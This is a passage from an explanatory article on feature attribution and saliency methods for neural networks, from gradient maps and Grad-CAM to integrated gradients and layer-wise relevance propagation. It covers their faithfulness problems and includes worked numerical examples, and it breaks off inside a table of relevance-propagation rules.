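# Feature attribution and saliency methods and their track record

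## What is a feature attribution, and what is it meant to tell us?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the model's output. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a loan application. With images, people usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture and call the result a saliency map. Much of the appeal of these methods is that a heatmap takes a few seconds to look at, whereas a modern neural network has far too many parameters for anyone to find the reason for a prediction by reading them.

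### The model as a function

Attribution methods treat a trained model as a function whose input is a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels becomes a list of 10,000 brightness values, and a loan application becomes a list of perhaps twenty entries. A classifier outputs a second list, with one score for each class. A feature is one entry in the input list, or a group of entries treated as a unit, such as the numbers that encode a single word.

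The raw score for a class is its logit. The softmax then converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Some methods explain the logit and others the probability, and the choice can matter. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred logits when searching for images that a network would score highly for a given class, because an image can also raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others. With two classes at logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second logit falls to −2, the first probability rises to 0.98, although its logit is still 2.

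Two other terms, gradient and baseline, come up often. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradients take little compute in a neural network, because a single backward pass yields all the slopes. A baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by the way people assign blame. To hold a cause responsible for an outcome, people compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

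Formally, given a model F, an input x with n features and a baseline (a reference input) x′, an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the prediction F(x). The attribution depends on both the input and the baseline.

An attribution in this sense explains one prediction, so it can differ from a ranking of features over a whole dataset. A bankruptcy flag that is blank for nearly every applicant will come low in a lender's overall ranking, but it may decide the outcome for an applicant who has it. Researchers commonly call explanations of single predictions "local" and explanations of the whole model "global". The same words also refer to two ways of scoring features for a single prediction, a use that *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) distinguishes from the first.

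### Sensitivity and contribution

The model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 13 for the input (1, 10). Its gradient, which measures the output's sensitivity to each feature, is (3, 1), so a small increase in x₁ changes the output three times as much as the same increase in x₂. Each feature's contribution is measured against a baseline, here (0, 0), where the output is 0. Of the 13, x₁ contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and x₂ contributes 1 × 10 = 10. Ranking the features by contribution therefore reverses their order by sensitivity.

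Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the same point with a financial example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose capital after ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the sensitivities, 1.05 and 10, which favor the second investment. The contributions, $105,000 and $10,000, explain how the final $115,000 arose, and most of it came from the first. Ancona and colleagues call the sensitivities "local" and the contributions "global", which is the second use of those words. They think people usually want contributions from an explanation, while sensitivities suit tasks such as finding the smallest change to an image that will fool a classifier.

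In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its sensitivity multiplied by its distance from the baseline, so each can be calculated from the other. Contributions therefore depend on the baseline, unlike sensitivities. In the small example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 10) changes the contributions to (3, 0). Neural networks are not linear, so the slope at the input may differ from the slopes between the baseline and the input, and multiplying the slope at the input by the distance may not give the change in output.

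The literature has not kept sensitivity and contribution distinct. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, researchers use "attribution", "relevance", "importance", "contribution", "sensitivity" and "saliency" as synonyms. A reader who mistakes a sensitivity for a contribution will draw the wrong conclusion from a correct number. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) includes a regression example in which three features have simple linear effects. The plain gradient gave each of them a score of about one throughout, and so did SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Those scores describe the slope accurately but do not show how far a feature moved any particular prediction.

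### What people want from the scores

Advocates of attribution have claimed several uses for it. The most basic is checking what a prediction is based on. Sundararajan and colleagues imagine a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan and shows the doctor which part of the scan led to the result, so that the doctor can judge when to discount it. A second use is debugging. A developer who sees a wrong prediction may want to know whether the model has learned a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but has no bearing on the task, such as the link between a snowy background and the label "wolf". People affected by a decision want to know what to change, and auditors and regulators may demand reasons as a matter of law.

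Consumer credit in the United States combines the last two. A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant of the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires that these "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The federal regulator stated in 2022 that this duty applies in full to complex algorithms and withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the underlying requirement remains in place after a 2026 revision of the rules (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

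Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed writing such notices by computing how much each factor contributes to the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, then listing the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues test the idea on an invented applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not lead the applicant to check it.

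Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also miss factors that contributed to the decision. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one changes nothing, so both would drop off the list. An applicant who wants advice and a regulator who wants an account of the decision need different information, and one list of scores may not provide both.

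Advice based on attributions must also account for the difference between the model and the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, caution that most attribution methods do not measure what would happen if someone intervened to change a feature. Paying off a credit card, for instance, may change several entries in the applicant's file at once, whereas an attribution method may vary one entry and hold the others fixed.

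### Faithful and plausible explanations

All of these uses assume that the scores describe the model correctly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this quality, faithfulness, from plausibility, which is much easier to observe. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model actually computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. A heatmap centred on a dog's face is a plausible explanation for the label "dog", but it is faithful only if the face drove the score. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

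Explanations can help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with sensible-looking highlights, and their own performance would improve, even though the highlights would bear no relation to how the model reached its output.

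Measuring faithfulness directly requires true scores to compare against, and normally nobody has them. Anyone who understood the model well enough to supply them would not need the explanation. Human annotators mark the region they think a model *ought* to use. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a photograph of a butterfly in which their method also gave weight to the leaf beneath it. If the result were checked against an annotator's box around the butterfly, the leaf would count as an error, though the model may well have relied on it.

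The mathematics alone does not determine the correct scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknown scores as features, but only one prediction to constrain them. In the example above, (3, 10) adds up to 13, but so do (13, 0) and (6.5, 6.5), and some further principle has to rule those out. A strange-looking map is therefore hard to diagnose, because the method may have failed or it may have correctly described a strange model. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose reasons they know, for instance by planting a shortcut in its training data, but they don't know the reasons of a model in ordinary use in advance.

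Explanations can then be tested only indirectly. Two common tests for text use the words that an explanation picks out as important. The sufficiency test keeps only those words and checks that the model's score holds up. The comprehensiveness test deletes them and checks that the score falls. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for the model to predict a favourable verdict. An explanation that picks out only "superb" passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin and colleagues prove a stronger result, that two such tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies whether an explanation is meant to identify words the model needed or words that were enough. That seems right, and it means that reporting only that a method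 "is faithful" is not very informative. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged the field to replace yes-or-no verdicts with degrees of faithfulness, judged for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

### Comparing two sets of scores

Many experiments compare attributions with each other because there are no known correct attributions to check them against. They compare attributions before and after a change to the model, or from two different methods. This requires a measure of how similar two sets of scores are, and two measures are common.

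Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. It runs from 1 for identical orderings through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for a complete reversal. With four features, swapping only the top two gives 0.8. The sensitivities (3, 1) and contributions (3, 10) from the earlier example give −1. Taking absolute values first can change the result completely. The vectors (5, −4, 1) and (−5, 4, −1) have a rank correlation of −1, but it becomes 1 when the signs are removed. For this reason, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) computes the correlation both ways.

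The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the two saliency maps as images. Engineers developed it to predict how good a compressed or distorted image would look to a viewer. It slides a small window over both maps, compares average brightness, contrast and the pattern of variation inside the window, and averages the results. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and 0 means they have no similarity. Because position counts, two maps that trace the outline of the same bird can score well even if they disagree about which pixels matter most. Neither measure directly tests faithfulness, since two maps can agree closely and both be wrong.

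### From image gradients to language models

Saliency maps for deep networks go back to 2013, when Simonyan and colleagues took a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs and computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel. In a linear model, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters, and they treated the network as roughly linear near a given image. They credited Baehrens and others with a similar technique, published in 2010, for Bayesian classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus instead slid a grey patch across the image and recorded how the class probability changed. Layer-wise relevance propagation (2015) passed the output score back through the network layer by layer, and LIME (2016) fitted a simple model around one prediction. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients, and SHAP applied a rule from game theory for dividing payoffs.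 Tests by Adebayo and colleagues raised systematic doubts in 2018. As language models became prominent, researchers sought to explain whole passages of text as well as class labels, and a model can now write out its own reasons, or a chain of intermediate steps, alongside its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) considers highlighted words, written reasons and chains of thought together, and finds an old difficulty in all three. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers judge faithfulness through proxies, and their verdicts can vary from one task or model to the next.

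## How do gradient maps and class activation maps locate evidence in an image?

The first saliency maps were made for image classifiers called convolutional neural networks, which work in layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer below and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of responses to one filter is called a feature map, or channel. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative responses with zero. Many networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. Gradient maps trace a class score back through all these layers to the pixels. Class activation maps stop at the last feature maps, where the grid is coarse but the filters respond to whole objects or to parts such as a dog's face.

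### Tracing the score back to the pixels

The simplest map is the gradient itself, the w in the linear approximation S(I) ≈ w·I + b that Simonyan and colleagues used for the class score S near a given image. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue entry, so they gave each pixel the largest of its three slopes, ignoring the sign:

M(i, j) = max over colours c of |w(i, j, c)|

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large values to lie on the object, which is plausible but does not follow from the mathematics.

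Ignoring a gradient's sign has a practical justification. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". They got clearer pictures by taking absolute values on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in most of this work. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset.

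Multiplying each slope by the value of its pixel gives a second method, gradient times input:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input is meant to measure how much each pixel contributes to the output, rather than how sensitive the output is to that pixel. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model. The maps also look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since a black-and-white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. If black has the value 0, the product is also 0 for every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background never appears in the map, however much the classifier relies on it.

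In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular filter deep in the network. Their deconvolutional network keeps one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and works back towards the image. At each layer it undoes the pooling, applies a ReLU to the signal and runs the filters in reverse. Max pooling discards the position of each maximum, so the forward pass records those positions in "switches", which are used to undo the pooling. The resulting pictures revealed artefacts in the early layers of a leading network, and Zeiler and Fergus improved its accuracy by shrinking the first filters from 11 to 7 pixels across and moving them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4.

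Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvolutional method matches ordinary gradient computation except at the ReLU. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) then built a network with no max pooling, and therefore no switches, and found that the deconvolutional method produced no sharp, recognizable structure for its higher layers. To fix this, they introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the ReLU rules of the gradient and deconvolutional methods.

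Suppose four ReLUs receive the inputs z = (1, 2, −3, −4) in the forward pass, and the class score is 5 times the first output, minus 6 times the second, plus 7 times the third, minus 8 times the fourth. The last two units output 0, so the score is 5 − 12 = −7. In the backward pass, the four units receive the signal R = (5, −6, 7, −8) from above. The methods differ in which entries of R they let through.

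| Method | Passes R down if | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | R > 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row is the true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. The deconvolutional rule passes a 7 back through a unit that was off and added nothing to the score. Guided backpropagation drops the −6, although the second unit made the score negative. Wang and colleagues consider it a clear drawback that neither modified rule can identify negative influence.

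Guided backpropagation produces crisp maps, but they are not specific to the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog and got nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer". Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, cite a likely reason: Nie and others showed that guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network both partly reconstruct the input image. A clean outline of a cat may therefore come from the photograph and be little evidence of why the network predicted "cat".

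### Why raw gradients look noisy

Plain gradient maps, by contrast, tend to look like scattered speckle that only roughly follows the object. Smilkov and colleagues considered that the speckle might be accurate because the network really does depend on pixels scattered around the image, but they favored the explanation that the gradient changes sharply with tiny changes to the image. To illustrate this, they gradually changed one image into another that looked identical to a person and tracked the gradient values for a single pixel. The values changed substantially, even though the model's classification stayed correct throughout.

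For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) stays within 0.1 of the straight line f(x) = x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Measuring the slope at one point would therefore tell you almost nothing about the general trend.

Gradient maps appear to get noisier as networks get deeper. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that gradients in standard feedforward networks look more and more like white noise as layers are added, and that residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers, greatly reduce the effect. That paper was about training, but Draelos and Carin blame the same effect for the noisy look of pixel-level maps. Wang and colleagues describe another hypothesis, from Kim and others, that irrelevant features can also switch ReLUs on, and the gradient then flows back through those units as usual. Kim and others' method, RectGrad, blocks the backward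 signal wherever its product with the activation falls below a threshold.

SmoothGrad takes its average over n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)], with each ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

In the one-dimensional example, averaging the slope over enough copies spread across several ripples gives a value close to 1, the overall trend of the line. For a large image classifier, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise at 10 to 20 percent of the pixel value range worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little difference. They inspected 200 random images and judged the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps.

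They also said that no ground truth was available, so they compared the maps by eye. Averaging is a sensible fix if the problem is small, local fluctuations in the slope. But if the network does rely on scattered pixels, averaging may hide that, and we can't tell which is the case from a cleaner picture. The smoothed map also still measures sensitivity, so a feature whose effect has levelled off will still score low if the slope is flat throughout the neighbourhood.

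The noise that SmoothGrad adds can push pixel values out of the valid range. For example, about half the noisy copies will make a fully white pixel brighter than white, a value no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, and puts their share as high as 12.6 percent, using a measure based on the probability of leaving the range.

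A gradient map's appearance also depends on how it is displayed. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless those values are capped, the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues capped them at the 99th percentile.

### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping, or CAM, avoids the long route back to the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that one type of network makes the location of its evidence easy to recover. In that type, global average pooling reduces each of the last feature maps to a single number, its average, and the class score is a weighted sum of those averages. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the value of channel k at cell (i, j), wₖ for the channel's weight for the class, and Z for the number of cells. Leaving out the constant term,

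S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)]

The second form only changes the order of addition. The expression in square brackets is the class activation map. It gives every cell a value, and the average of those values is exactly the class score. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image produces the heatmap.

Class activation mapping requires a particular architecture. To use it on standard networks, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every input, and then train the networks further. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

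Grad-CAM removes the restriction. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the weight wₖ with the average slope of the score with respect to channel k, which they could compute for any convolutional network without retraining it:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

In a network with global average pooling, every cell of channel k has the slope wₖ/Z, so the average slope αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map therefore differs from CAM's only by a constant factor, which disappears when the software rescales the map for display.

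If two channels, each with two by two cells, have class weights 3 and −2 and averages 2 and 1, the score is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. The Grad-CAM weights are 3/4 and −2/4.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | CAM (3A₁ − 2A₂) | Grad-CAM before ReLU (0.75A₁ − 0.5A₂) | Grad-CAM after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −6 | −1.5 | 0 |
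| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The CAM values average 4, which is the class score. Dividing each value in the last column by the column's maximum gives the brightness of the heatmap, which is 1 at the top left, 0.33 at the top right, 0 at the bottom left and 0.5 at the bottom right.

The bottom-left cell counted against the class, so the ReLU set it to zero and it appears dark. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only positive evidence because they thought negative cells probably belonged to other objects. They report that maps without the ReLU sometimes spread beyond the class and locate it less well. But with the ReLU, a viewer can't distinguish a region that counted against the class from one that had no effect. The values also no longer add up to the score, since the last column sums to 5.5 and the score is 4.

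The heatmap is blurry because its grid is coarse. The last feature maps of VGG-16, a standard network of the time, are 14 by 14, so for an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The map is even less precise than this suggests, because each cell's value also depends on pixels outside its square. A Grad-CAM map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat without showing whether the stripes mattered.

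Guided Grad-CAM adds the detail by enlarging the Grad-CAM map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The result shows the stripes on the cat and leaves out the dog. The location comes from the Grad-CAM map, but all the fine lines come from guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change from one class to another, so I would not read the stripes as evidence that the network used them.

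### What averaging the gradients can hide

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image. Draelos and Carin object that a network may use the same channel differently in different places, and that averaging the gradients erases this difference. For example, the two channels in the table could feed a final fully connected layer with a separate weight for every cell. In the table's order, the weights could be 0, 0, 1 and 2 for channel 1, and −2, 0, 0 and 0 for channel 2. The only nonzero product of activation and weight would then be 2 × 2 = 4 at the bottom right, so that cell would supply the whole score.

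The average weights are still 0.75 and −0.5, so Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap as before. It is brightest at the top left, where the contribution is now zero.

HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

This is gradient times input, with the last feature maps as the input. In the example it gives 4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM's highlighted areas were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's on natural photographs, but Grad-CAM can also highlight too little. From its map of one image labelled "potted plant", the network appeared to have relied on the plant alone, whereas HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the scene.

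The proof behind HiResCAM covers networks that end in a single fully connected layer, with the method applied to the last convolutional layer. It doesn't cover VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers. In networks with global average pooling and one final layer, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM agree, so the objection to Grad-CAM doesn't arise. The guarantee also applies only to cells of the feature map, so it can't establish which pixels inside or around a cell's square produced the activation.

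### How well the maps found objects

The original papers tested their maps on the ImageNet localization challenge, which asks for a label and a box around the object. A method fails if either is wrong, and the "top-5" version allows five guesses. The networks had learned from image labels alone, without any boxes. Simonyan and colleagues reached a top-5 error of 46.4 percent on the 2013 test set with plain gradients, against 29.9 percent for the challenge winner, which did train on boxes. Zhou and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues later published these error rates, in percent, on a shared validation set:

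| Map | Network | Top-1 label error | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | VGG-16 | 30.4 | 61.1 | 51.5 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 46.4 |
| CAM | VGG-16, altered | 33.4 | 57.2 | 45.1 |
| CAM | GoogLeNet, altered | 35.0 | 56.4 | 43.0 |

Both class activation methods, CAM and Grad-CAM, are clearly better than the plain gradient at locating objects. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM is more accurate than CAM when one guess is allowed, but less accurate when five are.

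The method used to draw a box from the map had a large effect on localization error. Zhou and colleagues normally kept the cells above 20 percent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch, which gave their GoogLeNet a top-5 error of 42.9 percent on the test set. With the same network and mapping method, they reduced the error to 37.1 percent by submitting a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third. That was close to the 34.2 percent of AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes. Simonyan and colleagues used colour segmentation to extend their maps over the rest of the object, because they expected the gradient to highlight only its most distinctive part.

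Localization is a flawed test of faithfulness because the evidence a network uses may be only part of the object or lie outside it. If a network recognizes a hen by its head, a faithful map should highlight the head, but the challenge rewards a box around the whole bird. Zeiler and Fergus found a channel in the top convolutional layer of their network that responded to grass in the background of several dissimilar pictures. If a classifier relied on that channel, a faithful map would highlight the grass and fail the test. A method that highlighted the middle of every photograph would do fairly well, since people tend to centre what they photograph. Good localization makes a map useful for finding objects, but a match with an annotator's box doesn't show what the network used.

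### Maps for vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps in their main layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. An additional class token collects information from the others, and the final classifier uses only that token. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens.

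Grad-CAM can still be computed by laying the patch tokens out as a grid and treating each entry in a token's list of numbers as a channel. This works only before the last attention step, because after it the patch tokens no longer affect the output and their gradients are zero. Sarpong and Commey argue in their 2026 survey that every heatmap depends on assumptions that its makers should report. The important assumption here is that a token still describes its own patch, but after many attention steps, the token for the top-left patch may carry information from anywhere in the image.

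Other methods track how a transformer mixes information between tokens. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, describe one that passes attention weights back from layer to layer and others that extend relevance propagation to the attention heads. They regard attention maps as partial and insufficient evidence of how a model decides, and chose to redesign the network. In their Hindered Transformer, attention adds information from the patch tokens to the class token but passes none between patch tokens. The patch tokens mix only through pooling, which averages two-by-two blocks of neighbours, so tokens in deeper layers cover larger areas of the image. The final class token is then a sum of patch contributions, and running the classifier on each contribution gives a map whose values add up to the logit, much as in CAM. The method splits a pooled token's contribution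 equally among the four tokens averaged to form it, and splits leftover constants equally among all the patches.

Jeanneret and colleagues report better results than recent interpretable transformers and after-the-fact methods on tests that insert or delete the highlighted regions, with what they consider a reasonable loss of accuracy. As with the method Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015, getting the exact map requires training a different network. Even apart from the pooling, the patches are not fully separate, because attention sets the weight of each patch by comparing it with all the others. Changing one corner of the image can therefore alter the contribution credited to another.

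## How do some methods make the scores add up to the prediction?

A feature can raise a model's output and still have a gradient of zero, a problem researchers call saturation. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2, the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of x = 0, but the slope is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give the feature a score of 0.

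Removing features one at a time does not solve the problem, for the same reason that correcting one of two bad credit factors may change nothing. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which outputs 1 at (1, 1) and still outputs 1 if only one feature drops to 0. They also describe a fault in gradient times input at thresholds. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input is 0 when x is just below 10 and slightly more than 10 when x is just above it, although the output barely changes.

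Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT instead fix a total and divide it among the features. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the total is F(x) − F(x′), the model's output for the input x minus its output for the baseline x′. A method satisfies completeness if its scores always sum to this difference.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues measure the slope all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x, along a straight line:

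IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along this line, and the factor in front is the distance feature i moves. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output.

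Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the integrated gradients. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), so the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).

The proof still holds for a ReLU network, which has kinks, as long as the line only crosses them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example where it fails. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the slopes, and therefore the scores, are undefined.

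Software replaces the integral with the average slope at evenly spaced points. For the saturated example, five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) have slopes 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 percent of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and adding steps if the two differ. This checks only the total, so it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out.

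Completeness also allows scores to be added in groups. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for one molecule that a chemistry network predicted to be active against a biological target. They calculated that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 percent of the prediction score and that all other pairs contributed −3 percent.

The scores can mislead when they add up to a change in probability. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which the logit is the sum of two features and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, and the first feature gets a score of 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is still almost 1, but the two features split the increase, so each gets 0.25. The first feature's score has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the logit instead of the probability.

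### Why a straight line?

Any path from the baseline to the input gives a complete set of scores, by much the same proof. Take F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The straight line gives each feature 0.5. If x₁ moves first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves, and the scores are (0, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues needed further axioms to choose between paths:

| Axiom | Requirement |
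|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero score |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output has a score of 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same attributions |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores |
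| Symmetry preservation | Two features that are interchangeable in the model, with equal values and equal baselines, have equal scores |

"Sensitivity" here means a yes-or-no requirement, not the slope. Completeness implies it, because when only one feature has changed, that feature must account for the whole difference in the prediction.

Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to argue that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later researchers found counterexamples to both claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn review the claims and repair them.

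The first claim requires an extra axiom that no feature may have a negative score if moving features from the baseline towards the input can never lower the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. A method that uses a single path is a special case.

The second claim fails because symmetry preservation applies only to features with equal values and equal baselines, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore also require that changing units not change the scores, so that a temperature gets the same attribution in Fahrenheit as in Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every input. Among methods that use a single path on which no feature reverses direction, only integrated gradients satisfies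 both this requirement and symmetry preservation.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and others introduced in 2015, works backwards through the network. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its own score. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. If neuron i sends the value xᵢ to neuron j through the weight wᵢⱼ, the basic rule is

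Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

The fractions for each receiving neuron sum to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance, which is called the conservation rule. If a neuron has a bias, a constant added to its weighted inputs, some of the relevance can go to the bias instead of reaching the features.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 has inputs (1, 2) and weights (3, −1). The inputs contribute 3 and −2, which sum to 1, so the basic rule gives them relevances of 3 and −2. Three common variants divide the same relevance differently:

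| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.25) | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gamma (γ = 0.25) | 2.14 | −1.14 | 1 |
| Positive weights only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

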